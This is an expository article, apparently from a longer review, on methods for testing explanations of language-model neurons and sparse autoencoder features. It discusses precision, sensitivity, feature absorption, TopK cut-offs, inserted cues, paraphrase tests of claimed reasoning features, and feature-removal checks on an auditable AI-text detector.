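If an explanation covers every token that activates a neuron, plus half that number of tokens that don't, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.67. It would score about 0.82, enough for the neuron to count as well explained. Huang and colleagues' averages, 0.64 and 0.50, correspond to a correlation of about 0.57. The comparison is rough because real activations vary in size, but it suggests that the written sentences exposed errors that did not appear in the scoring texts.

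Summarize and Score (SASC) also tests an explanation with text generated from it. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a language model summarizes the short phrases that activate a unit most, then writes new text to fit the summary. The score is the unit's mean activation on this text minus its mean on unrelated text, in standard deviations. In a test on artificial units with known labels, SASC recovered the right label 88 percent of the time. SASC measures how strongly the unit responds, while Huang and colleagues count only whether it activates. But SASC does not search for other strings that activate the unit, as they do, so a unit that responds to both colours and bakeries could score well as a colour unit.

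### Patterns in the errors

The false activations sometimes pointed to a better explanation. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective. In one pair, the pandemic had a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations had a similar distribution for both kinds of adjective. It seems to respond to descriptions of how big a change is, whether big or small, although the top-activating examples had suggested only small changes.

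The team inspected 100 explanations with false activations and found at least six that involved opposites, such as "above" for an explanation about "below".

The neuron for days of the week also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it missed some days that had no "on" before them. A label such as "day or platform after 'on'" would account for these results but not for "every Wednesday evening", which activated the neuron without an "on". A crossed design like the one for dogs and snow, with days and platforms each appearing with and without "on", could separate the effect of the day or platform name from the effect of "on".

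Most false activations had no clear connection to the explanation, though they often formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect if a single neuron helps represent several concepts. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested groups of neurons with similar explanations. They trained a linear probe, which adds up the neurons' activations with learned weights and predicts the concept is present if the total is high enough.

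| Neurons in the probe | F1 with neurons chosen by explanation | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

When a probe uses 16 neurons, choosing them by their explanations improves its F1 by only 0.04. It can apparently recover much of a concept from almost any 16 neurons in the layer, so its success is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

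### Encoded and used

The tests so far concern what a neuron encodes. Even if the model uses the neuron, the explanation may not reveal what for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The model could use it to indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or to count sentences. The explanation would be the same in both cases, and tests with written sentences could not distinguish them.

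Bills and colleagues had a way of testing an explanation's effect on the output, which they called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted from the explanation, and measured how much the model's output changed:

score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(mean)

D(predicted) is the average change in the model's output when the predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(mean) is the average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them. If these are 0.002 and 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. This score weights errors by how much they change the model's output, but it takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation.

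Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether neurons carry the concept in their explanation, by swapping in activations from another prompt, as in the earlier example of the year after 2023. They call this an interchange intervention. If b is the prompt that the model is answering, s is another prompt from the same template and z is the neuron's activation on s, a neuron that carries the concept should give

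answer(b, with a set to z) = answer(s)

The share of prompt pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The team devised tasks for six common concepts. GPT-2 XL had to convert miles to kilometres, put a verb in the past tense, name a country's capital or choose the right pronoun for a name. It could solve all the tasks without an intervention, so a wrong answer could not come from a lack of ability. For each task, the team filled a template with at least 30 strings and formed 256 random pairs. They then replaced the activations of 1 to 100 percent of the neurons, choosing them by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs.

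On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones. They did better than random for numbers, but far worse than the neurons chosen by activation. The random neurons are an important control because accuracy can be well above zero even if an intervention does nothing. In the pronoun task, for instance, if half of the names take "she", about half of all random pairs have the same correct answer before anyone changes a neuron.

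Replacing all the neurons changed the model's answers in every task, and in the first layer the 20 percent that best tracked the concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The team found no task in which replacing a single neuron was enough to change the answers. The model may still use each of these neurons, because if hundreds of them encode the same year, replacing one leaves the others unchanged. The results are clearer evidence against the explanations, because the layer did contain neurons that mattered for the concept, and their activations identified them much better than GPT-4's descriptions did.

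### Phrases without clear boundaries

More than 30 percent of the explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean toppings, other Italian dishes or both. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks.

How the tester interprets an explanation can determine the result. Suppose a neuron activates only on full stops. If the tester takes the explanation to mean full stops only, the explanation's precision is 1. If the tester includes other punctuation and writes ten sentences ending in full stops, five in question marks and five in exclamation marks, the precision is 0.5. An explanation such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is even harder to test, because the tester would first have to decide how many activations on the 1990s are compatible with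 "mostly".

Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences so that a neuron wouldn't fail the test because of a disagreement about wording. This is a fair way to test an explanation, but the precision of 0.64 therefore applies only to clear cases, and the boundaries of the concepts remain untested.

They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations. A one-line pattern for four-digit numbers beginning with 19 or 20 determines whether any given string matches, but nobody can write a comparably short program for sarcasm or appreciation. For such concepts, researchers could publish the test strings with each explanation, including some near misses, so that readers would know which interpretation of the explanation the researchers tested.

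### Sensitivity without an explanation

Neurons may simply be a poor choice of unit, and SAE features were supposed to be better because each one should represent a single concept. But when a feature fails to activate, either the feature or its explanation could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation. Their method has four steps:

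1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten with the highest activations and five sampled from the rest with a preference for stronger ones. Each includes ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
2. Show these texts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for new ones that share their common traits and vary in the same ways.
3. Run ten of the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
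4. Calculate sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate the feature.

For a feature about watermelons, one of the generated texts mentions a watermelon-eating competition.

The team applied this method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity, but of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but if every feature's true sensitivity were 0.9, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or lower by chance.

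The new texts might have failed because they lacked the relevant property. To check this, annotators compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that had activated the feature. Only one of the 62 failed texts was rated "unrelated". So if these features follow a consistent rule, people don't readily see it in the text.

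The position of the target word, the one that was supposed to activate the feature, explains some of the failures. About 30 percent of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before this word, and failures were more common in these texts. Eight features had a high interpretability score but a sensitivity of zero, and three of them may have scored zero because the new texts began with the target words.

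Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. Features in wider SAEs activate less reliably on texts that resemble their own examples, even though wider SAEs are supposed to find more specific concepts.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the much lower precision of 0.64 for GPT-2 XL's neurons. Tian and colleagues excluded features too rare to supply 15 examples and features that stayed active on fewer than 90 percent of their own shortened examples. The second rule removed 51 percent of the features they examined in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 percent in those with a million. In another collection of 112 smaller SAEs, the same rule raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The excluded features may well be good ones that depend on a longer context,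 but their sensitivity is largely unknown.

Leaving out the explanation also makes the test easier to pass. In early trials, adding an automated description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it. The team thinks this is because such descriptions are sometimes too general. A feature can therefore be reliable even if its published label isn't.

### Features with exceptions

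In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one reason why SAE features miss cases. They studied features for the first letter of a word, which a program can check for any word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and recorded the activations at the word itself. They also trained a linear probe for each letter to measure how much of this information was available to the SAE.

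In one SAE from layer 3, feature 6510 seems to detect words starting with S, and it has an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier for them. But it doesn't activate on "short", even though the probe classifies this word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

The team checked whether feature 1085 indicated the first letter in place of the main feature. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as the main feature does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other feature did. This effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the feature that lay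 along the probe's direction before setting it to zero.

They call this feature absorption, and it results from training SAEs to use few features at a time. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs both to reconstruct the word "short", with a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the word just as well with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. The training penalty favours this second solution because it uses fewer features and less total activation, but the "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "short".

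Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's version of the first activated only if the second was absent. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features correctly.

To count absorbed words in real SAEs, the team first found the features that together best detect a letter, since an SAE may reasonably have separate features for "L" and "l". They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these features activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and was aligned with the probe.

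absorption rate = (absorbed words) / (words that the probe classifies correctly)

If the probe recognizes 1,000 words, the letter's features miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 meet the conditions, the absorption rate is 6 percent. The features' sensitivity relative to the probe is 85 percent. The absorption rate is conservative because it leaves out cases where several features absorb the letter together or the main feature activates only weakly. It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied information about the first letter to a later position in the text.

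The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had trained, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter test to evaluate a newer SAE design and counts a feature as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4.

The method of Tian and colleagues would probably overlook many cases of absorption. If a "mathematics" feature never activates on algebra because a narrower feature has absorbed it, none of its 15 examples will be about algebra. They also instruct the language model not to introduce new kinds of variation, so the new texts will be about geometry or statistics, and the feature may get a sensitivity of 1. Sentences written from the label "mathematics" would include algebra and show that the feature fails to activate on it. Tests with and without an explanation therefore detect different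 failures, and an experimenter who runs only one can overestimate a feature's reliability.

### Losing a place among the top k

Features can also miss cases because of how the SAE decides which of them are active. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score for each input, keeps the k highest and sets the others to zero, so a feature can fall silent because others have overtaken it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens when GPT-4o rewrites a text without changing its meaning. (This is a different Huang from the 2023 study of neuron explanations.)

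They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and grouped the features by how often they activate. The sensitivity of rare features, which they define as those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, fell from 0.650 in an SAE with 3,072 features and k = 32 to 0.585 in one with 12,288 features and k = 128. The sensitivity of the most common features stayed above 0.95.

These two SAEs differ in both width and k, so the team trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The sensitivity of rare features, averaged over the widths, was 0.645 with k = 32, 0.591 with k = 64 and 0.497 with k = 128. Their sensitivity averaged over the values of k hardly changed with width (0.570 to 0.589). The SAEs with larger k reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would favour one whose rare features are less sensitive.

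The team attributes the loss to many features scoring close to the cut-off. When they grouped the selected features by how far their scores exceeded the cut-off, 94.1 percent of those in the closest group lost their place after the rewrite, compared with 0.6 percent in the farthest. In one example, the original text says that the band BIGBANG "transcends language", and the rewrite says it "surpasses language barriers". One feature ranked 128th for the original, the last place selected, and 155th for the rewrite.

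They then added a training penalty for features that fall behind their closest competitors when the text is reworded. On texts not used to develop the penalty, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The penalty raised this sensitivity by 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered it by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B, so the improvement may not carry over to other models.

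The figures also depend on how the team measured activation. Before applying the SAE, they averaged the model's activations over all tokens in a text, although they had trained the SAE mainly on single tokens. If a feature responds strongly to one word, averaging in the rest of the sentence could dilute that response and put the feature near the cut-off. The results also leave out most features. In the largest SAE, about 11,900 of the 12,288 features were active at least once, but only about 3,100 were common enough to measure.

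Tian and colleagues found instead that sensitivity rises when more features are active at once. Both findings could be correct if a larger k makes strong activations more reliable but also adds many weak, unreliable ones. Tian and colleagues started mainly from texts with a feature's strongest activations, while *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* includes texts on which the feature barely activates. Raising k lets through more weakly supported features, which a small change in wording can easily remove. It also makes features active more often, so a feature that counts as rare with k = 128 might have been too infrequent to measure with k = 32.

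## Inserting cues into text and rewriting it without them

A sentence written to test a unit may differ from its control sentences in almost every word. Experimenters can reduce these differences by editing an existing text, either inserting a cue or rewriting the text without it.

### The same misspelling in code and in prose

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used edits like these in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to support an unusually abstract label. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active when a short Python program for adding two numbers contained a misspelt variable, with "left + rihgt" in place of "left + right".

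Several labels fitted this example, and the team tried to rule them out one by one.

| Possible label | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in Python | The same bug in the languages C and Scheme | The feature activates |
| Typos of any kind | "rihgt" in a message about walking directions | It stays silent |
| Typos in code | Dividing by zero, and calling a function with invalid input | It activates |

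They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. It also activated on dataset examples with other errors, such as array overflows and attempts to add a string to a number. In a footnote, they add that they haven't shown it covers every kind of error, and that they suspect other features represent other kinds.

The comparison between code and prose is informative because the misspelt word is the same in both. But the prose was a chat message asking for a simpler route, which differs from a program in many ways. A misspelling in a comment in the program would be a closer control. Another useful edit would be to misspell the variable everywhere it occurs. The program would then contain a typo but run correctly, so a feature that responds to errors should not activate.

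The invalid-input example also makes the label less certain. It calls a function to print a message −1 times, which Python runs without an error, printing nothing. The feature may therefore respond to code that looks wrong, whether or not it fails.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggested that the label might fit only the feature's largest activations. If the weaker activations did something else, removing the feature would also impair another of the model's abilities.

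Another feature in the same SAE responds to functions that add numbers, and even smaller edits test it. It activates on the function name "bar" if the program defines "bar" as x + y, but not as x * y. It also activates if "bar" calls a second function that adds, but not if that function multiplies. The name "bar" is the same in every version, so the name alone can't activate the feature.

To find out whether Claude uses the error feature, the team changed the feature's activation directly. Forcing it to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program. Forcing it to a large negative value made the model give the answer that a faulty program would have given without the bug. Both results would also be expected if the feature merely predicted an error message. But with a slightly different prompt, the negative value made the model rewrite the program without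 the bug, which is harder to explain as mere prediction of an error message. The team warns that this last result depends on the details of the prompt.

Templeton and colleagues found it difficult to measure sensitivity because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, after deleting any English in brackets. The feature had the highest average activation of all features in every example. Translation is an extreme paraphrase that replaces nearly every word and keeps the meaning, so for this feature at least, the English name can't be the only effective cue.

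### Features that seem to detect reasoning

It is much harder to judge whether a passage contains reasoning than whether a program contains an error. To find SAE features that represent reasoning, several studies have compared activations on a model's chain of thought (the step-by-step text it writes before an answer) with activations on other text, and interpreted the features with the largest differences as reasoning features. But words like "wait", "but" and "let" are unusually common in chains of thought, so a feature that detects one of these words would also show a large difference.

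Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features by inserting cues and paraphrasing. They began with a mathematical argument for why an SAE might favour the cue over the reasoning. They write a model's activations on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in all reasoning texts, and a is its strength. The second part, b·g, represents everything that varies between these texts, such as phrasing and division into steps. It is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, all perpendicular to each other and to v₁.

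They then look for the coefficients z that minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty for activity:

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The columns of W are the k directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, the best solution moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue's coefficient shrinks to a − λ/2. The other directions typically have coefficients of only b/√(k − 1), which fall below λ/2 when k is large enough.

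For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue's coefficient is then 0.8, so the cue keeps 64 percent of its squared length. On average, about 50 percent of the varying part's squared length remains if that part is spread over 4 directions, and about 1 percent remains if it is spread over 100.

Ma and colleagues present this argument as motivation, not as a full account of how SAEs learn. They also assume much of what they are trying to explain, since they give the cue a fixed direction and reasoning none. If all reasoning texts shared a direction for reasoning itself, the penalty would preserve that direction as easily as the cue's. Whether such a direction exists is an empirical question.

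They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. Specificity: it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. No spurious correlation: it doesn't activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when the vocabulary, tone or style changes but the logic does not.

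### Choosing the candidates

The main experiments use three layers from each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and one layer from a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning texts come from two collections, s1K-1.1, which contains solutions to 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which contains step-by-step answers to questions on many subjects. This gives 14 combinations of model, layer and collection. The comparison texts are passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text.

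They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d between reasoning and other texts, and kept the top 100 for each combination. The average d of these candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04, so most of them distinguish the two kinds of text fairly well.

However, the two kinds of text differ in much more than reasoning. Solutions to mathematics problems contain symbols and technical terms that are rare in general text, and language models wrote the solutions in s1K-1.1. Some of the top 100 features will therefore respond to notation or style rather than reasoning. Explanations of the same problems by the same model, without the step-by-step working, would have been a better-matched control.

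The two collections also produced very different lists. Depending on the layer, only 11 to 16 of the 100 candidates appeared on both lists for the smaller Gemma 3 model, and 12 to 32 for the larger one. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both, so the small overlap already suggests that most candidates respond to something more specific.

### Inserting the words that activate a feature most

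For each candidate feature, the team ranked tokens, pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams) and runs of three (trigrams) by the feature's average activation on them in the reasoning texts. They then inserted highly ranked ones into 500 texts without reasoning and compared the feature's activations on edited and unedited texts.

Four of the eight insertion methods added three single tokens, for example at the beginning, spread through the text or in place of randomly chosen words. The other four used bigrams or trigrams, in some cases to keep a token together with the words that often come before it. Three tokens make up less than 5 percent of a 64-token text.

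The team classified each feature by the method that produced the largest d. The table gives the four classes and the results for the larger Gemma 3 model at layer 22. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if insertion had no effect.

| Class | Cut-off | Features, s1K-1.1 | Features, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d ≥ 0.8 and p < 0.01 | 23 | 33 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 ≤ d < 0.8 and p < 0.01 | 6 | 8 |
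| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 ≤ d < 0.5 and p < 0.05 | 16 | 15 |
| Context-dependent | d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05 | 55 | 44 |

With the mathematics texts, 45 of the 100 candidates (23 + 6 + 16) responded to insertion, and with General Inquiry, 56 did. Across the main experiments, the share ranged from this 45 percent to 90 percent, which the smaller Gemma 3 model reached at two layers. In further experiments, the share was 43 percent in some tests of the older Gemma 2 models, and it reached 95 and 96 percent when the team ranked candidates by measures other than d.

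These percentages count weak responses along with strong ones. If activations follow two bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.2 means an edited text has a higher activation than an unedited one only about 56 percent of the time. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, between 43 and 56 percent of the candidates responded, but only 1 or 2 percent were token-driven. Choosing the best of eight methods also makes the effects look somewhat larger.

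The team also compared activation sizes for the larger Gemma 3 model at layer 22. On the mathematics candidates, the average activation was 417 on unedited texts, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning texts, from which they conclude that insertion raises activations to the level of real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by this measure insertion closes only about a third of the gap. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the averages.

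The comparison texts were unedited, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from disturbing the text in any way. For about 70 percent of these candidates, the most effective method was to put the tokens at the beginning, where they form a meaningless opening with no context. Inserting three equally common tokens that don't usually activate the feature would provide a control. Running the whole test on SAE features unrelated to reasoning would also help. If 90 percent of those features responded to the tokens that usually activate them, the result would be evidence about SAE features in general more than about reasoning.

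### Texts written to contradict the label

Candidates classed as context-dependent had shown little response to inserted words, so they could still have represented reasoning. The team examined 248 of the 364 such features in the main experiments, with up to 20 for each combination. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to find counterexamples in several steps:

1. It receives the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating reasoning texts, with the activation at each token, and proposes what the feature detects.
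2. It writes five texts that fit this proposal but contain no reasoning, in the hope of activating the feature.
3. It paraphrases five of the top-activating reasoning texts, keeping the meaning and the reasoning but changing the vocabulary, syntax or style, in the hope of silencing the feature.
4. The team runs these texts through the model and SAE, and the process repeats until there are at least three valid counterexamples of each kind, or for up to ten rounds.
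5. Gemini 3 Pro reviews all the results and classifies the feature.

A text without reasoning counts as a false activation if the feature's activation exceeds half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counts as a missed case if the activation stays below 5 percent of that maximum. Activations between these thresholds count as neither.

Gemini 3 Pro classified none of the 248 features as genuine and was highly confident about 236 of them. An appendix gives the total as 153 instead of 248, and reports that three quarters of those needed only one or two rounds. Tests of three more models also found no genuine features among another 117.

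Ma and colleagues published counterexamples for 20 features from one combination, and some are convincing. Feature 13167 activates on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It responds strongly when the narrator needs to core an apple, spot a suitcase at the airport or catch their breath, none of which involves much reasoning. Feature 444 seems to respond to nouns such as "process", "question" and "topic". It activates on an editor's comments about a badly written paragraph, but not on a paraphrase in which the writer still has to subtract 27 from 100 and explains why they need to borrow. This is a clear missed case, because the paraphrase keeps both the reasoning and the first person.

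Other paraphrases changed more than the wording. In many of the originals, a writer plans an answer, noting what they need to consider and where they should begin. The paraphrases often turn the plan into a statement of fact. One of them is a single sentence explaining that surrounding information helps AI systems understand what a user wants. It may keep the subject of the original, but it doesn't show anyone working out an answer. A feature that tracked planning should not activate on it.

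Some texts that supposedly lack reasoning also contain it. In one, the narrator wonders whether a car's tyres are properly inflated, decides to look for the recommended pressure on the door, and needs to figure out which tyre looks low. The narrator is reasoning, though about an everyday problem. Activation on this text counts against a label like "mathematical reasoning", but it is only weak evidence against a label like "working out what to do next".

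The verdicts therefore depend on how a language model classifies reasoning. Human annotators could read the texts without seeing the activations and judge whether each one contains reasoning, much as annotators did for SAE features in an earlier study of sensitivity. It would also help to change one thing at a time, with one paraphrase that replaces the vocabulary but keeps the first-person planning and another that removes the planning but keeps most of the vocabulary.

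### Whether an effective cue rules out reasoning

Even if every text were correctly labelled, a feature's response to inserted words would not show that reasoning has no effect on it. Suppose a feature has the following mean activations.

| | Cue words | No cue words |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10 | 4 |
| No reasoning | 6 | 0 |

Inserting the cue into text without reasoning raises the activation from 0 to 6. If the standard deviation is 3, Cohen's d is 2, and the feature counts as token-driven. But reasoning also raises the activation by 4, whether or not the cue is present. The feature responds to both the cue and the reasoning, so describing it only as a detector of cue words would be incomplete.

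The mean of 4 for reasoning without the cue distinguishes this feature from one that responds only to the words, and paraphrasing would reveal the difference. However, the team paraphrased texts only for context-dependent features. For the 45 to 90 percent of candidates that responded to insertion, the experiments show that the words are enough to raise the activation, but not how these features respond to reasoning without the words.

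The invented feature would still fail the criteria, because it activates on text that merely contains the right phrases. Ma and colleagues describe their definition as intentionally strict. It excludes any feature that responds substantially to wording, even if it also responds to reasoning. By this standard, they are right that the features that failed are not genuine reasoning features, but this doesn't show that none of the features has anything to do with reasoning.

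The search for counterexamples is also a strict test, because Gemini 3 Pro could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three of each to succeed. A feature might therefore fail even if it is a useful but imperfect indicator of reasoning. The earlier audit of GPT-2 XL explanations showed that it can be hard to find a unit that tracks even something as simple as days of the week without mistakes.

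The best way to tell whether the procedure is too strict would be to check that a feature known to be genuine passes the same tests. Ma and colleagues don't report such a positive control in the main text or the appendices. All 248 features may have failed because none represents reasoning, or because the procedure would reject almost anything. The convincing counterexamples favour the first explanation for some features, but they can't establish it for the whole set.

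A good positive control might resemble Claude's addition feature, which responds to what a function does rather than to its name. An experimenter could give that name to functions that multiply, then rewrite the addition differently, for example by calling another function. If Gemini 3 Pro still classified the feature as a response to superficial wording, the procedure would be at fault. An experimenter could also train a linear probe for reasoning on texts in which the cue words are equally common whether or not the text contains reasoning. If even that probe failed the criteria, they might be impossible to meet in practice.

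Ma and colleagues similarly limit their conclusions. They tested single features selected by their activations, and they don't rule out features that respond to both cues and reasoning. A model could also spread information about reasoning over many features or represent it nonlinearly. They advise treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis and then trying to refute it.

They also increased three of the candidate features in the larger Gemma 3 model while it answered difficult questions. On a mathematics test, accuracy was 26.7 percent without the increase and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 percent with it. On a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. The abstract calls these changes minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 37.9 to 13.6. The changes also show little about what the features represent, because adding twice a feature's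 maximum activation could disrupt the model whatever the feature stands for, and the mathematics test had only 30 problems.

### Removing one described feature from a document

Gemini 3 Pro had to preserve the reasoning in a text and change almost everything else, but a rewriter can also remove one described property and preserve the rest. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used this kind of edit in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* to check the explanations behind a detector of AI-written text.

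One method for detecting AI-written text aims to let people inspect the detector's decisions. It passes a document through a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at four layers. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describes each SAE feature in at most 20 words, then tests the description by using it to predict how strongly the feature activates on 50 documents. The detector can be limited to features whose predicted and real activations have a rank correlation above 0.7. It adds up their activations with learned weights to decide whether a person or an AI wrote the document. On new texts from the collection used for training, one such detector had an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for an ordinary neural detector.

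The detector had three versions. The first used publicly available SAEs, and the second used the same SAEs after further training on texts for the detection task. For the third, the team also trained the language model to detect AI-written text. They tested each version on COLING, a varied collection of documents, and on academic peer reviews.

For the removal test, they took 500 human and 500 AI documents from each collection. For every active feature that contributed to a decision, they gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the feature's description and asked it to paraphrase the document to remove only that feature. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's importance score, which is the effect the feature should have according to the detector's own calculation. The table gives the results for detectors limited to well-described features.

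| Documents and detector | Shift in targeted feature | Average shift in other features | Effects with the predicted sign | Rank correlation with predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING, public SAEs | 0.38 | 0.12 | 59.9% | 0.41 |
| COLING, further-trained SAEs | 0.37 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.54 |
| COLING, further-trained model and SAEs | 0.63 | 0.27 | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| Peer reviews, public SAEs | 0.63 | 0.07 | 89.2% | 0.81 |
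| Peer reviews, further-trained SAEs | 0.55 | 0.12 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Peer reviews, further-trained model and SAEs | 0.74 | 0.14 | 99.1% | 0.80 |

The shifts are normalized changes in activation. In every case, the targeted feature changed more than the others, so the descriptions helped the rewriter identify what to remove. The other features serve as a control for side effects, a control that is missing when a photograph is edited with a grey patch or a repainted background.

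Limiting the detector to well-described features made the edits more selective. Without this limit, the version with a further-trained model shifted the targeted features in COLING documents by 0.25 and the others by 0.22, so a rewrite meant to remove one feature changed the others almost as much. With the limit, the shifts were 0.63 and 0.27.

Small side effects can still add up. Suppose a rewrite shifts the targeted feature by 0.74 and each of 30 others by 0.14. If all have equal weight and push the decision the same way, the others contribute 30 × 0.14 = 4.2, more than five times as much as the target. In practice, many of these shifts would cancel out, but you can't attribute a change in the detector's decision after such an edit to the targeted feature alone.

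The type of feature probably explains much of the difference between the two collections. Important features in the peer reviews include the word "thorough" and double colons after bold headings, which a rewriter can remove without changing anything else. In COLING, the most important features found with the public SAEs often concerned a document's subject or format, such as software licences and web code. A rewriter probably cannot remove features like these without changing the rest of the document.

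Dugan and colleagues write that if their explanations were completely faithful, removing a feature by rewriting would change the output by exactly its importance score. Rank correlation is a weaker test because it depends only on the order of the changes, not their size. The correlation would be the same if every rewrite had a tenth of the predicted effect. The correlations of 0.80 and 0.81 therefore show that removing features with higher importance scores tended to change the output more, but not that the scores accurately predicted the size of the change.

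The team also had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrite 2,500 whole documents written by AI. In one condition, they asked it only to make the text more human. In another, they gave it the active features with their descriptions and importance scores and asked it to remove those associated with AI. In both conditions, they told it to change less than 30 percent of the tokens. The detectors classified at most 8.7 percent of the documents as human after the simple request. This share was substantially higher when Gemini had the feature descriptions, and it reached 60 to 100 percent after three rounds, each with a new list of features.

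The simple request is a good control because the same model rewrote the same documents with the same limit on changes. Its low success rate shows that paraphrasing alone rarely changes the decision. Dugan and colleagues take the high success rate with descriptions as evidence, though not definitive proof, that the lists of features are relatively complete. The need for further rounds suggests some caution, because many documents still had enough signs of AI after the first rewrite for the detector to recognize them. Either the list had left some out or the rewriter had failed to remove them.

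Removing a cue also can't reveal that a description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the language model will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and the description will get a perfect score. When a rewriter deletes "Tom", the activation disappears, just as the description predicts. Inserting "Tom" into texts without "Hello" would expose the error, because the feature wouldn't activate. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns that a program could match exactly. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

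## Agents that propose, test and revise explanations

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to test one at a time. Several groups therefore use agents, which are language models that can run code, use tools and choose their next step from the results. Most of these agents first look at a unit's top-activating examples and propose one or more explanations. They then make inputs that should activate the unit if an explanation is right, and often inputs that should not activate it. They measure the unit's activations on these inputs, revise the explanation and repeat until an explanation passes their tests or they reach their limit on rounds.

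### One feature from start to finish

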